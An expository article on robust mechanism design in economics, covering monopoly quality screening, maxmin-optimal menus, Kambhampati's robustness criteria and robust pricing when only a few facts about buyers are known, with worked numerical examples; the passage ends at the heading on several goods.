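# Robust mechanism design when the distribution of buyer types is unknown: maxmin, perfectly robust and properly robust mechanisms

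## What is the seller's problem, and how is it solved when the distribution is known?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write the rules of a transaction when the participants know things that the rule-writer does not. For example, a regulator does not know a utility's true costs, and a manufacturer does not know which customers care enough about quality to pay for its best model. The field began with Leonid Hurwicz's work in 1960, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize. In the standard, Bayesian form of the theory, the designer has a probability distribution, or prior, over what the participants know, and picks the rules with the best average result.

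Robust mechanism design does not assume that the designer has a reliable prior. Its most common criterion, maxmin, ranks mechanisms by their worst-case performance. Many mechanisms are usually tied for best under maxmin, and two stricter criteria from Kambhampati's *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), perfect robustness and proper robustness, eliminate some of them. This work builds on a problem with one seller and one buyer, which economists first solved for a known distribution of buyer types.

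### The model

Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, studied a monopolist who sells one kind of good at several levels of quality. Producing a unit of quality q costs c(q). The buyer wants at most one unit and values it at u(q, θ), where the buyer's type θ is a number that measures taste for quality. Only the buyer knows θ. If they trade at price p, the buyer gains u(q, θ) − p and the seller earns p − c(q). If they don't trade, the buyer gains nothing.

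Mussa and Rosen let θ vary continuously. Kambhampati uses a finite list of types, θ₁ < θ₂ < … < θₙ, which leads to the same economic conclusions with less calculus. The analysis relies mainly on two assumptions about tastes. Every type values higher quality more, and any given improvement in quality is worth strictly more to a higher type than to a lower one. Economists call the second property increasing differences, or single crossing in its calculus version.

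Suppose there are three types of buyer, θ = 1, 2 and 3. A buyer of type θ values quality q at θq, and the seller's cost of producing it is q²/2. Trade with type θ creates a surplus of θq − q²/2, which is largest at q = θ. So the efficient qualities are 1, 2 and 3, and they create surpluses of 0.5, 2 and 4.5. A seller who could see each buyer's type would charge 1, 4 and 9 and keep the whole surplus.

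A seller who cannot see types has to make everyone the same offers, and at those prices types 2 and 3 prefer the basic version, quality 1, to the versions meant for them. Type 3 gains nothing by paying 9 for quality 3, but gains 2 by buying quality 1 at a price of 1. Type 2 likewise gains 1 by switching to quality 1. If both buy the basic version, the seller earns 0.5 from each, instead of 2 from type 2 and 4.5 from type 3.

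### Reducing every possible sales procedure to a menu

The seller could post a price list, haggle, send out a questionnaire, or run several rounds of offers. The revelation principle lets her consider only direct mechanisms instead of all such procedures. Allan Gibbard introduced its first version in 1973, and Roger Myerson later gave it its most general form. In a direct mechanism, the buyer reports a type and fixed rules turn the report into an outcome. Here the rules are an allocation rule Q, which gives each reported type a quality, and a payment rule P, which gives it a price.

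To prove this, suppose that m(θ) is the best way for a buyer of type θ to play a given procedure. Replace the procedure with a direct mechanism that takes a report θ′ and delivers whatever m(θ′) would have delivered. If a type-θ buyer gained by reporting θ′, that buyer would also have gained by playing m(θ′) in the original procedure, which contradicts the assumption that m(θ) was the best choice. So truthful reporting is optimal, and the outcome is the same as before.

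Two conditions describe the direct mechanisms that work. Incentive compatibility requires that no type gains by reporting another:

u(Q(θ), θ) − P(θ) ≥ u(Q(θ′), θ) − P(θ′) for all types θ and θ′.

Individual rationality requires that no type loses by taking part:

u(Q(θ), θ) − P(θ) ≥ 0 for every type θ.

In practice, a single buyer doesn't have to report anything. The seller posts a list of quality and price pairs, and the buyer picks one. Kambhampati's definition also allows lotteries over qualities, but with value θq and cost q²/2 a lottery is wasteful, because the buyer values it at its average quality while the seller's expected cost is higher than the cost of producing that average.

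The argument requires the seller to stick to the announced menu. Suppose the best menu offers nothing to low types. Once a buyer has declined to buy, the seller has an incentive to make a cheaper offer, and buyers who expect this will wait. The model rules this out by assuming that the seller can commit to the menu.

### Why the qualities determine the prices

With n types, there are n(n − 1) ways for one type to imitate another, and each adds a constraint on the menu. In *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, Rochet and Stole review the standard argument that only n − 1 of these constraints matter, which is easy to carry out in the three-type example.

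Incentive compatibility requires that quality never fall as the type rises. If type 2 prefers its own offer to type 1's, the price gap P₂ − P₁ is at most 2(q₂ − q₁). If type 1 prefers its own offer to type 2's, the gap is at least 1 × (q₂ − q₁). Both can hold only if q₂ ≥ q₁, and the same reasoning applies to any pair of types.

Next, suppose that no type gains by imitating the type just below. Then type 3 doesn't gain by imitating type 1 either, because the step from q₁ to q₂ costs at most what it is worth to type 2, and it is worth even more to type 3. The same argument applies to longer downward jumps. The higher types will also participate if the lowest type does, because each can take the lowest type's offer and values it at least as highly as that type does.

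Finally, the remaining constraints bind, meaning they hold with equality at the best prices. If type 2 strictly preferred its own offer to type 1's, the seller could earn more by raising the prices of types 2 and 3 by the same small amount. Type 3's choice between the two upper offers would not change, and nobody would trade down. If type 1 valued its offer at more than the price, the seller could raise every price together. Type 1 also would not choose type 2's offer, because the extra quality is priced at type 2's valuation, which is higher than its own.

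The highest prices compatible with a given set of qualities are therefore

P(θ₁) = u(q₁, θ₁),

P(θⱼ) = P(θⱼ₋₁) + u(qⱼ, θⱼ) − u(qⱼ₋₁, θⱼ) for each higher type θⱼ.

Each step up the menu raises the price by exactly what the extra quality is worth to the type meant to take it. For the efficient qualities 1, 2 and 3, this gives prices of 1, 3 and 6 and profits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Kambhampati calls a menu with efficient qualities and these prices "efficient and maximal". Probabilities have not mattered so far because, whatever the seller believes about buyers, raising a price that can be raised without changing any buyer's choice never lowers profit, and it earns more whenever the type paying that price turns up.

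The higher types still keep some surplus. Type 2 pays 3 for a good worth 4, and type 3 pays 6 for a good worth 9. This surplus is the information rent, which a buyer keeps because it could pass for a lower type. In the example, type 2's rent equals q₁ and type 3's rent equals q₁ + q₂. Mussa and Rosen's continuous version has the same form, with an integral of the lower types' qualities in place of the sum. A type's rent depends only on what the seller offers to the types below, not on its own quality.

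Because the constraints bind, buyers are indifferent between their own offer and the next one down, so the theory has to assume that they choose the one intended for them. In *Screening with Discrete Types and Discrete Contracts*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) examine this assumption in the reverse problem, where a buyer procures from a supplier with private costs. Without the assumption, the designer must make the intended choice strictly better. If money is infinitely divisible, any extra payment that does this could be smaller, so no best menu exists. Francetich and Schipper show that a best menu does exist when money has a smallest unit, and that the resulting menus are essentially the usual ones. A seller can therefore break ties with a discount as small as a cent.

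### The best qualities under a known prior

What remains is to choose the qualities, and now the prior matters. Let ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ be the probabilities of the three types. The seller's profit from each type is the surplus minus that type's rent, so her expected profit is

ρ₁(q₁ − q₁²/2) + ρ₂(2q₂ − q₂²/2 − q₁) + ρ₃(3q₃ − q₃²/2 − q₁ − q₂).

The quality q₁ appears in type 1's surplus and is subtracted from the profit from types 2 and 3. Setting the derivative of expected profit with respect to q₁ to zero gives q₁ = 1 − (ρ₂ + ρ₃)/ρ₁. The same method gives q₂ = 2 − ρ₃/ρ₂ and q₃ = 3.

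The fraction in these formulas is the inverse hazard rate, h(θᵢ): the total probability of all types above θᵢ, divided by the probability of θᵢ itself. In the general model the seller picks, for each type, the quality that maximises

u(q, θᵢ) − c(q) − h(θᵢ) × [u(q, θᵢ₊₁) − u(q, θᵢ)],

subject to quality not falling as the type rises. Myerson named this expression the virtual surplus. The term in square brackets is the extra rent that the next type up, and every type beyond it, collects when θᵢ's quality is q. The more buyers there are above θᵢ for each buyer at θᵢ, the more expensive that rent becomes and the further the seller lowers the quality. Nobody sits above the top type, so its h is zero and it gets the efficient quality.

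Mussa and Rosen show why the seller gains by offering some buyers a lower quality than they would willingly pay for. If she starts from the efficient menu and cuts type 1's quality from 1 to 0.9, the price falls by 0.1 and the cost by almost as much, so she loses only 0.005 on each type 1 buyer. But the basic version is now less attractive to types 2 and 3, so she can charge each of them 0.1 more. Near the efficient quality, the loss is always tiny compared with the gain, so some cut always raises her profit unless there are no higher types.

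With equal probabilities, h(1) = 2 and h(2) = 1, so the cuts are large. The formula gives type 1 a quality of −1, which is set to 0, and type 2 a quality of 1. The menu has qualities 0, 1 and 3 at prices 0, 2 and 8, and the seller's profits are 0, 1.5 and 3.5. Her expected profit is 1.67, compared with 1 from the efficient menu.

Buyers lose more than the seller gains. Their average rent drops from 1.33 to 0.33, and the total surplus from trade drops from 2.33 to 2. Type 1 buyers, who would have bought a modest product at a price above its cost, buy nothing. Such exclusion is a normal feature of the solution. In an example from Mussa and Rosen with tastes spread evenly from zero upwards and quadratic costs, the monopolist serves only the upper half of the buyers a competitive market would serve.

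### How much depends on the prior

Nothing about the buyers' tastes or the seller's costs has to change for the best menu to look completely different.

| Probabilities of types 1, 2, 3 | h(1), h(2) | Qualities | Prices | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2, 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 8 | 1.67 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 1.67, 3 | 0.33, 3, 7 | 0.90 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 9, 2 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 9 | 2.70 |
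| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.43, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 8 | 1.00 |

When low types are common, the seller offers three products, with the middle one close to efficient. When high types are common, she sells a single premium product and turns away 40% of buyers. Only the top quality is the same in every row.

In the last row, the formula gives type 1 a quality of 0.57 and type 2 a quality of 0, because type 2 is rare and type 3 is more common. No menu can do this, because quality cannot fall as the type rises. The seller instead sells both types the same product, with quality 0.5, the average of the two formula values weighted by the types' probabilities. Mussa and Rosen call this bunching, and found the same averaging rule in their continuous model.

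A mistaken prior can be expensive. If the seller believes the third row and posts the single premium product at 9, but the second row is true, she earns 0.45, half of the possible 0.90. The reverse mistake earns her 2.01 instead of 2.70. The equal-probability menu is a compromise between these two, but it sells nothing to type 1. If nearly all buyers are of that type, it earns almost nothing, while a plain product at a price of 1 would have earned 0.5 from each of them.

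Sales records give limited information about the distribution of types. A seller who has only ever offered the premium product at 9 learns how many buyers are of type 3, but not how the rest divide between types 1 and 2. A new product has no sales records.

Some work that drops the "common prior" does not solve this problem. Francetich and Schipper, for instance, do not require the two parties to share a belief about types, but their designer still has one, and each menu they derive is optimal for some range of such beliefs. If a seller cannot tell whether the second or third row of the table is closer to the truth, knowing that each has its own best menu does not help her choose between them. The economist Robert Wilson made a related criticism of game theory in general, that it assumed too many such probability assessments were common knowledge.

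Researchers have proposed several replacements for the average over a prior. In *Robust Contract Design*, Pavan considers a designer who has a model but does not fully trust it, and discusses worst-case guarantees alongside criteria based on regret or on the share of the attainable surplus. The simplest replacement keeps the menus, the constraints and the price formula, but the seller chooses the menu with the highest expected profit under the least favourable distribution that the seller considers possible.

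## What does maximising the worst case decide, and what does it leave open?

The seller starts with a candidate set, which contains the distributions of buyer types that she considers possible. Each menu has an expected profit under each of these distributions, and the lowest of them is the menu's guarantee. The maxmin criterion ranks menus by their guarantees. In symbols, the seller solves

max over mechanisms m of [ min over distributions F in the candidate set of E_F v(m, θ) ],

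where v(m, θ) is her profit from type θ under m. Economists call a solution maxmin optimal, or robust.

If the seller knows the list of types but nothing about how common each one is, every distribution over the list is possible, and a menu's guarantee is its lowest profit from any single type. Expected profit is an average of the profits from each type, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them, and it equals the smallest when all buyers are of the least profitable type. In the three-type example, the efficient menu earns 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and guarantees 0.5. The menu that is best when the types are equally likely earns 0, 1.5 and 3.5 and guarantees 0.

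### Why judge a menu by its worst case?

One argument comes from decision theory, and starts with an observation by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn from the first urn to the same bet on the second, and they also prefer the first urn when betting on black. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, because red and black can't both have a probability below one half. A worst-case rule does explain them, because if any mixture is possible in the second urn, the lowest expected value of either bet on it is zero, compared with $50 for the first.

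Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* derives this rule from principles of choice. One is uncertainty aversion, which means that a person who is indifferent between two bets must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Another is that mixing both bets with the same sure payoff must not change which one the person prefers. Together with standard conditions such as transitivity and continuity, these principles hold exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. The theorem does not fix the size of that set. If it contains only one distribution, the person is an ordinary Bayesian, so the axioms support caution in general but give no special support to a seller who considers every distribution possible.

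In mechanism design the motive was more practical. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, a survey by Carroll (2018), opens with textbook mechanisms that depend too finely on their assumptions to be believable. In one, two bidders have values between 0 and 1 for an object. Their values are identical with probability one half and otherwise independent. The seller gives the object to the higher bidder at their reported value, and makes each bidder accept a side bet that pays the bidder 1 if the two reports match and costs 1 if they differ. The bet is fair for an honest bidder, but a bidder who lies is certain to lose it, and the loss is larger than anything the lie could gain. So both report honestly, and the seller collects the object's full value. But if the values match only 40% of the time and the bidders know it, each honest bidder expects to lose 0.2, and neither takes part.

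Carroll traces worst-case contracting to a 1978 paper by Hurwicz and Shapiro, who looked for the contract that guarantees the largest share of the attainable profit whatever the agent's cost of effort, and found that it pays the agent half the output. Chung and Ely applied the maxmin criterion in 2007 to an auctioneer who does not know what bidders believe about one another. Carroll applied it in 2015 to an employer who knows only some of the actions open to a worker, and found that the best guarantee comes from a linear contract, which pays the worker a constant share of output.

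Critics object that real decision makers rarely maximise their worst case. Carroll replies that they rarely have complete priors either, and that both extremes can be useful models. He also suggests reading the criterion less literally, as identifying a property of the mechanism that might help explain why a contract is popular even if nobody has calculated a worst case. He notes that this explanation works only if the criterion singles out that contract. It does single out linear contracts, but it usually gives a much less definite answer for a seller who considers every distribution possible.

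### A game against Nature

Economists often describe the maxmin problem as a game between the seller and an imaginary opponent called Nature. The seller picks a mechanism, Nature picks a distribution of types, and Nature loses whatever the seller earns.

If the seller moves first, Nature responds with the worst distribution for her menu, so the most she can secure is the highest guarantee of any menu. If Nature moves first, the seller responds with the Bayesian optimal menu, so Nature picks the distribution for which that menu earns the least. The seller earns at least as much moving second as moving first. When the two amounts are equal, the game has a saddle point, which is a menu and a distribution such that the menu is optimal against the distribution and the distribution is the worst for the menu.

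The two amounts can differ. In *Procurement without Priors*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) study a buyer who does not know a supplier's costs and wants to secure the largest possible fraction of the surplus. They note that the amounts typically differ when both sides must make deterministic choices, and that closing the gap often requires randomisation.

In the seller's problem, Nature's choice is already random, because it is a distribution over types. The seller may randomise too, but she doesn't need to. Suppose she tosses a coin between the efficient menu and a menu with only quality 1 at a price of 1. She could instead offer the average menu, with qualities 1, 1.5 and 2 at prices 1, 2 and 3.5. A buyer's gain from each possible report is then the average of the gains under the two menus, so honest reporting is still best. Her profits are 0.5, 0.875 and 1.5, compared with 0.5, 0.75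 and 1 from the coin toss, because two moderate qualities cost less to produce than one low and one high.

The minimax theorem needs this averaging property. In Maurice Sion's 1958 version, the order of moves does not matter if each side can average its choices, payoffs behave well under averaging, and one side's set of choices is closed and bounded. The set of distributions over a finite list of types is closed and bounded.

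Kambhampati uses the theorem to prove (Proposition 2) that a mechanism is maxmin optimal if and only if it is a Bayesian best reply to some distribution that puts probability only on the types from which the mechanism earns least.

To prove the "if" part, suppose m is a best reply to such a distribution μ. Then m's expected profit under μ equals its guarantee. No other mechanism has a higher expected profit than m under μ, and a mechanism's guarantee is never higher than its expected profit under μ. So no other mechanism has a higher guarantee than m.

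For the "only if" part, let m be maxmin optimal with guarantee g. By the minimax theorem, there is a distribution ν under which no mechanism earns more than g. Since m earns at least g under every distribution, it earns exactly g under ν, so it is a best reply to ν. Since m earns at least g from every type, its average under ν can equal g only if ν puts all its probability on types that yield exactly g under m.

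A maxmin seller therefore acts like a Bayesian with a particular pessimistic prior. Kambhampati cautioned in *Proper Robustness and the Efficiency of Monopoly Screening* (2024), the earlier version of the same paper, that in general a mechanism can have the highest guarantee without being part of a saddle point. By the minimax theorem, this cannot happen when there are finitely many types.

### Which menus have the highest guarantee?

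A menu is robust exactly when the lowest type gets its efficient quality and pays its full value for it, and no other type is less profitable (Kambhampati, Proposition 5).

The highest profit the seller can guarantee is the surplus from efficient trade with the lowest type, which is 0.5 in the example. No menu can guarantee more, because the lowest type never pays more than its value, and the seller's profit from that type therefore cannot exceed the surplus from the trade. The seller can guarantee 0.5 by selling only one product, quality 1 at a price of 1. Every type buys it, because higher types value it more than type 1 does.

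A menu is therefore robust if and only if it earns at least 0.5 from every type. Only one offer to type 1 achieves this, because any other quality, or any lottery over qualities, creates a smaller surplus, and any lower price leaves part of the surplus with the buyer. The other types need only bring in at least as much as type 1. The same argument holds for any list of types that satisfies the model's assumptions.

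In the game against Nature, the worst-case distribution is the one in which every buyer is of type 1. It is the only distribution under which the seller cannot earn more than 0.5, because the efficient menu earns more whenever type 2 or type 3 has positive probability.

A menu can be a best reply to this distribution without being robust. Suppose the seller offers quality 1 at a price of 1 and quality 4 at a price of 7. Type 1 buys the first product, and type 2 is willing to buy the second, which costs 8 to make. If all buyers are of type 1, no menu does better, because nobody buys the loss-making product. But the menu loses 1 on every buyer of type 2, so its guarantee is −1. This is why Proposition 5 needs its condition on the other types and Proposition 2 requires a distribution that is worst for the menu.

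### Why the lowest type no longer gets a worse product

With equally likely types, cutting type 1's quality from 1 to 0.9 raises the Bayesian seller's average profit from 1 to 1.065. A maxmin seller rejects the cut because it lowers her guaranteed profit, which is her profit from type 1, by 0.005. The gains come from the other types, which don't affect the guarantee.

The inverse hazard rate, which determines the size of the Bayesian seller's distortion, gives the same result. If all buyers are of type 1, this rate is zero at type 1, so there is no distortion.

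Kambhampati describes this lack of distortion at the bottom as reversing the Bayesian rule of no distortion at the top. The maxmin criterion also doesn't require the top type's quality to be undistorted. Types 2 and 3 have zero probability under the worst-case distribution, so the inverse hazard rate at type 2 is zero divided by zero. Under that distribution, the seller has no reason to prefer one quality to another for these buyers, as long as each brings in at least 0.5.

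### How much the criterion leaves open

Kambhampati illustrates this with two types, 1 and 2. Type 1 must get quality 1 at a price of 1. Let type 2's offer be quality q at price p. Type 2 would gain 1 from the basic product, so it accepts its own offer only if 2q − p ≥ 1, which means that p is at most 2q − 1. The seller's profit, p − q²/2, must be at least 0.5. Combining the two, there is a suitable price whenever

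2q − 1 − q²/2 ≥ 0.5, or equivalently (q − 1)(q − 3) ≤ 0.

So type 2's quality q can be anything from 1 to 3. Type 1 never gains by taking type 2's offer, because any price that gives the seller a profit of 0.5 is at least q, type 1's value for that quality. For general types θ₁ and θ₂, the range runs from θ₁ to 2θ₂ − θ₁, and its midpoint is the efficient quality, θ₂.

| Quality for type 2 | Prices that pass | Highest profit from type 2 | Surplus from trade with type 2 |
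|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.625 to 2 | 0.875 | 1.875 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3.625 to 4 | 0.875 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The criterion doesn't determine the price either. A seller who offers quality 2 has the same guarantee whether they charge 2.5 or 3, although they earn 0.5 less from every type 2 buyer at the lower price.

With three types the range is wider. If type 2 gets quality 1, type 3 can get any quality from 1 to 5. The first five menus in the following table are all robust, and the last is the Bayesian optimum for equally likely types.

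| Qualities | Prices | Profits from types 1, 2, 3 | Guarantee | Average profit if types are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 7 | 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| 1, 1, 5 | 1, 1, 13 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 3 | 1, 5, 5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 8 | 0, 1.5, 3.5 | 0 | 1.67 |

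A seller who only maximises the worst case could pick the menu that averages 1.17 or one that averages 0.50. Some of the menus the seller could pick never earn more than the efficient menu and sometimes earn less.

According to Carroll, a worst-case analysis typically adds something when guessing the worst case and solving the ordinary Bayesian problem would not have given the same result, perhaps because that Bayesian problem has many solutions and the maxmin criterion helps to choose among them. Here the worst case is easy to guess, but its Bayesian problem has many solutions. The maxmin criterion removes those that earn less than 0.5 from some type, which is a small improvement.

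### A single indivisible good

Maximising the worst case gives a definite answer when the seller has no quality to choose. Suppose the seller has one object, already produced, and the buyer values it at 1, 2 or 3. A mechanism sets a price and a probability of getting the object for each type.

By Proposition 5, the lowest type must get the object for certain and pay 1. Incentive compatibility requires higher types to be at least as likely to get the object, so types 2 and 3 also get it for certain. They must then pay the same price as type 1, since otherwise everyone would report whichever type pays least. The only robust mechanism is therefore a take-it-or-leave-it price of 1. With one object, the seller has nothing better to offer higher types, whereas in the quality problem the seller could always sell them something better than the basic product, and the criterion put few restrictions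 on what that should be.

This price is a cautious choice. It earns 1 whatever the distribution. A price of 2 earns 1.33 on average when the types are equally likely, but nothing if all buyers are of type 1. Even a price of 1.01 would earn nothing in that case, so its guarantee is also zero.

Maximising the worst case also gives a definite answer only if selling to the lowest type is profitable. If the seller makes the object only after the buyer agrees to pay, and making it costs 1.5, she can't profit from type 1, and the highest possible guarantee is zero. Any price of 1.5 or more achieves this guarantee, including a price so high that nobody ever buys.

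The same thing happens if the buyer's value might be zero. Carroll calls the maxmin problem uninteresting when the seller knows only that the value lies between 0 and 1, because the worst case is a buyer who will pay nothing, and no mechanism guarantees a positive profit. To get a more useful answer, the seller has to rule out some distributions. Bergemann and Schlag (2011) do this in *Robust monopoly pricing* by considering only distributions close to a known one.

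## How should a single good be priced when a few facts about buyers are known?

Sellers who don't know the full distribution of buyers' values usually know something about it. Past sales or a survey might give a fair estimate of the average value, or a distribution that is roughly right. Each such fact removes distributions from the candidate set. This never lowers the seller's best guarantee, and it often raises the guarantee and narrows the choice of mechanism.

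A seller has one finished good and one buyer, whose value v for it lies between 0 and 1. If she knows nothing more, the most revenue she can guarantee is zero. A mechanism gives a buyer with value v the good with probability q(v), which can't fall as v rises. The seller can run any such mechanism by drawing a random price that is at most v with probability q(v), since the buyer takes the good whenever the price is no higher than v. Let R(v) be the average payment from a buyer with value v.

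### Knowing the average value

Suppose the seller knows only that the average value is 0.5. *Robust Selling Mechanisms* (Carrasco, Luz and colleagues, 2015) gives two reasons why this might happen. She may have enough data to estimate an average but not a whole distribution. Or the buyer may at first expect the good to be worth 0.5, then learn more before buying, in ways the seller can't predict.

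A single fixed price guarantees the seller little revenue here. If she charges 0.5, nearly all buyers might have values just under 0.5, with a few at 1 to keep the average at 0.5, and she would sell almost nothing. At a lower price p, the worst case again puts every buyer either just below p or at 1. For the average to be 0.5, a share (0.5 − p)/(1 − p) of buyers must be at 1, so she earns p(0.5 − p)/(1 − p). Her best fixed price is about 0.293, which guarantees 0.086.

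Chen, Hu and Wang, in *Screening with Limited Information*, give a small example of how to improve on a fixed price. The buyer values the good at 0, 1/2 or 1, and the average is again 1/2. A fixed price of 1/2 guarantees only 1/4, because half the buyers might have value 0 and half value 1. The seller could instead offer a choice between the good for 2/3 and a lottery ticket for 1/3 that wins the good with probability 2/3. The buyer with value 1/2 is just willing to take the ticket, and the buyer with value 1 is just willing to buy the good outright. The three types then pay 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which is two thirds of their value in each case. The seller's average revenue is therefore two thirds of the average value, or 1/3, for every distribution with that average.

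The general solution also makes revenue a straight line in the buyer's value. Nature can reach any point on a line between two points of the graph of R by mixing buyers at those two values. To find a mechanism's guarantee, take the lines that stay on or below the graph and choose the one that is highest at v = 0.5. Its height there is the guarantee. If that line is a(v − c), the guarantee is a(0.5 − c). Revenue above the line does not raise the guarantee, and Carrasco and colleagues prove that the best mechanism has none, except at values below c, where the line is negative and the seller earns zero.

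It remains to find prices that produce this revenue. A buyer with a slightly higher value than v also buys when the price falls in the small gap between the two values, and then pays about v. So the slope of R at v is v × q′(v). Setting this equal to a gives

q′(v) = a/v, and therefore q(v) = a ln(v/c) for v between c and 1.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the steepest possible slope is a = 1/ln(1/c), and the guarantee becomes (0.5 − c)/ln(1/c). A lower c brings in more buyers but flattens the line. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

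c(1 + ln(1/c)) = 0.5,

and putting this back into the formula shows that the guarantee equals c itself. The solution is c ≈ 0.187. Prices run from 0.187 to 1, with half of them below 0.43, and the guarantee is 0.187, more than twice what a fixed price can offer.

### The distribution that makes every price earn the same

No mechanism can guarantee more than 0.187, because one of the candidate distributions limits every mechanism to that amount. In this distribution, the share of buyers with a value of at least p is 0.187/p for every p between 0.187 and 1, which leaves 18.7% of buyers with a value of exactly 1. Any price in that range earns p × 0.187/p = 0.187, so economists call this an equal-revenue distribution. Its average is c + c ln(1/c), where c = 0.187. This equals 0.5, so the distribution belongs to the candidate set. When the seller knows the distribution, no mechanism for selling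 one good beats the best fixed price, so no mechanism earns more than 0.187 under this distribution.

Chen and colleagues explain this with the demand curve, which shows the share of buyers who would pay each price. The area under the curve is the average value, which is fixed at 0.5, and the revenue from a price is the area of a rectangle that fits under the curve. The worst-case curve makes the largest such rectangle as small as possible. Lowering the curve wherever a rectangle is larger than the others leads to a curve on which all the rectangles have the same area.

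The same paper uses the minimax theorem to show that the gain from 0.086 to 0.187 equals what a seller limited to fixed prices would gain from seeing Nature's distribution before choosing her price.

The seller gives up some revenue for this protection when the distribution is favorable. The next table compares the random price with two fixed prices when buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

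| Pricing rule | Guarantee if the average is 0.5 | Average revenue if values are uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price 0.5 (best for uniform values) | 0 | 0.250 |
| Fixed price 0.293 | 0.086 | 0.207 |
| Random price from 0.187 to 1 | 0.187 | 0.197 |

A seller who would have correctly guessed that the distribution is uniform gives up about a fifth of her revenue. The random price earns slightly less than the cautious fixed price in this case, because it is sometimes far too high.

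Random prices are also difficult in practice because the seller has to commit to the first price she draws. Pınar and Kızılkale (2016), in *Robust screening under ambiguity*, study only deterministic mechanisms, partly because randomised prices may be hard to put into practice. Lottery tickets avoid the problem, and Chen and colleagues point out that online games already sell items this way, with published odds.

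### Other facts about a single distribution

The guarantee above depends heavily on the upper limit of 1. If the average is still 0.5 but values can go up to 10, the calculation becomes c(1 + ln(10/c)) = 0.5 and the guarantee falls to about 0.087. The worst-case distribution can now reach the same average with a few very high values and low values for everyone else. Without an upper limit, the guarantee falls to zero. Pınar and Kızılkale cite work by Kos and Messner showing that a seller who knows only an interval for the average earns nothing in the worst case, and needs an upper limit or a variance to do better.

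Carrasco and colleagues extend their method to any statistic that is the average of some increasing function of the value. Revenue is then linear in that function rather than in the value itself, and the worst case is still an equal-revenue distribution. For example, a seller might know that the average of v² is 1/3, as it is for uniform values. Revenue must then be linear in v², so its derivative, v × q′(v), is proportional to v, and q′(v) is constant. The seller draws her price uniformly from a range that starts at 1 − √(2/3), or about 0.184, which is also her guarantee. Knowing that the average value is 0.5 gives her almost the same guarantee, although the random price has a different distribution.

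A limit on the spread of values also helps the seller. As the limit loosens, the best fixed price first falls and then jumps up. *Distributionally robust monopoly pricing* (2024) takes as known the average value, the highest value and an upper bound on the standard deviation. The best fixed price is always one of two candidates. While the bound is tight, few buyers can have values far from the average, and the seller charges less as the bound loosens. Once the bound is loose enough, it no longer affects the worst case at the higher candidate price, and the seller switches to that price. With an average of 0.5 and a highest value of 1, the switch comes when the bound is about 0.35, and the price jumps from about 0.22 to 0.29. Loosening the bound further doesn't change the price.

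Knowing the average also changes the answer for a seller who can vary quality. With no facts about the distribution, a robust menu gives the lowest type its efficient quality. In a companion paper, *Robust Mechanisms*, Carrasco, Luz and colleagues (2015) find that a seller who knows the average type should exclude the lowest types and make her profit rise linearly with the buyer's type above the cut-off. With the value θq and the cost q²/2 from the three-type example, but types anywhere between 0 and 1 and an average of 0.5, their formula excludes types below about 0.26 and guarantees a profit of about 0.064. Exclusion works because the worst-case distribution must have the known average. If it has more buyers at the bottom, where the seller earns nothing, it must also have more near the top, where she earns most.

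### Distributions close to a known one

A seller with a decent estimate of the whole distribution may want protection only against moderate errors in it. Bergemann and Schlag study this case. They treat a distribution as within ε of the estimate if one can be turned into the other by changing the values of a share ε of buyers by any amount and all other buyers' values by at most ε.

In the worst such distribution, the fraction ε of buyers with the highest values value the good at zero, and everyone else values it at ε less than before. This reduces sales as much as possible at every price. As Pınar and Kızılkale explain, the worst distribution is therefore the same whatever price the seller chooses, so the seller has no reason to randomise and picks the best fixed price against it. If the reference distribution is uniform, a price p earns p(1 − p − 2ε). The best price is 0.5 − ε, which guarantees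 (0.5 − ε)². With ε = 0.05, the price drops from 0.5 to 0.45 and the guarantee is 0.2025.

Bergemann and Schlag find that the price is lower than it would be without uncertainty, and Carrasco and colleagues, citing the same paper, report that it keeps falling as the neighbourhood grows. For small neighbourhoods, the lower price loses very little revenue. If the uniform reference is exactly right, the price of 0.45 earns 0.2475 instead of 0.25.

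The answer depends on how closeness is measured, however. Another common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Under this measure, Nature can use its whole allowance to push buyers from just above the price to just below it, so the worst distribution depends on the price and randomising helps again. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) shows that the worst case is a truncated equal-revenue distribution. Nature lowers the reference demand curve only at prices that would otherwise earn more than the target.

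For uniform reference values and an average movement of about 0.031, this gives a guarantee of 0.20. The seller achieves it by drawing a price between 0.28 and 0.72, with a probability density proportional to 1/p as before. The best fixed price guarantees only 0.14.

When there are only finitely many possible buyer values, the seller may not need to adjust the price for uncertainty about the distribution. Pınar and Kızılkale find that when the seller knows only that the true probabilities lie within a small enough Euclidean distance of the reference probabilities, the price that is best for the reference distribution is also best in the worst case. Only finitely many prices are worth considering, and if one is strictly better than the others under the reference distribution, it stays best after a small enough change in the probabilities.

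### Several goods

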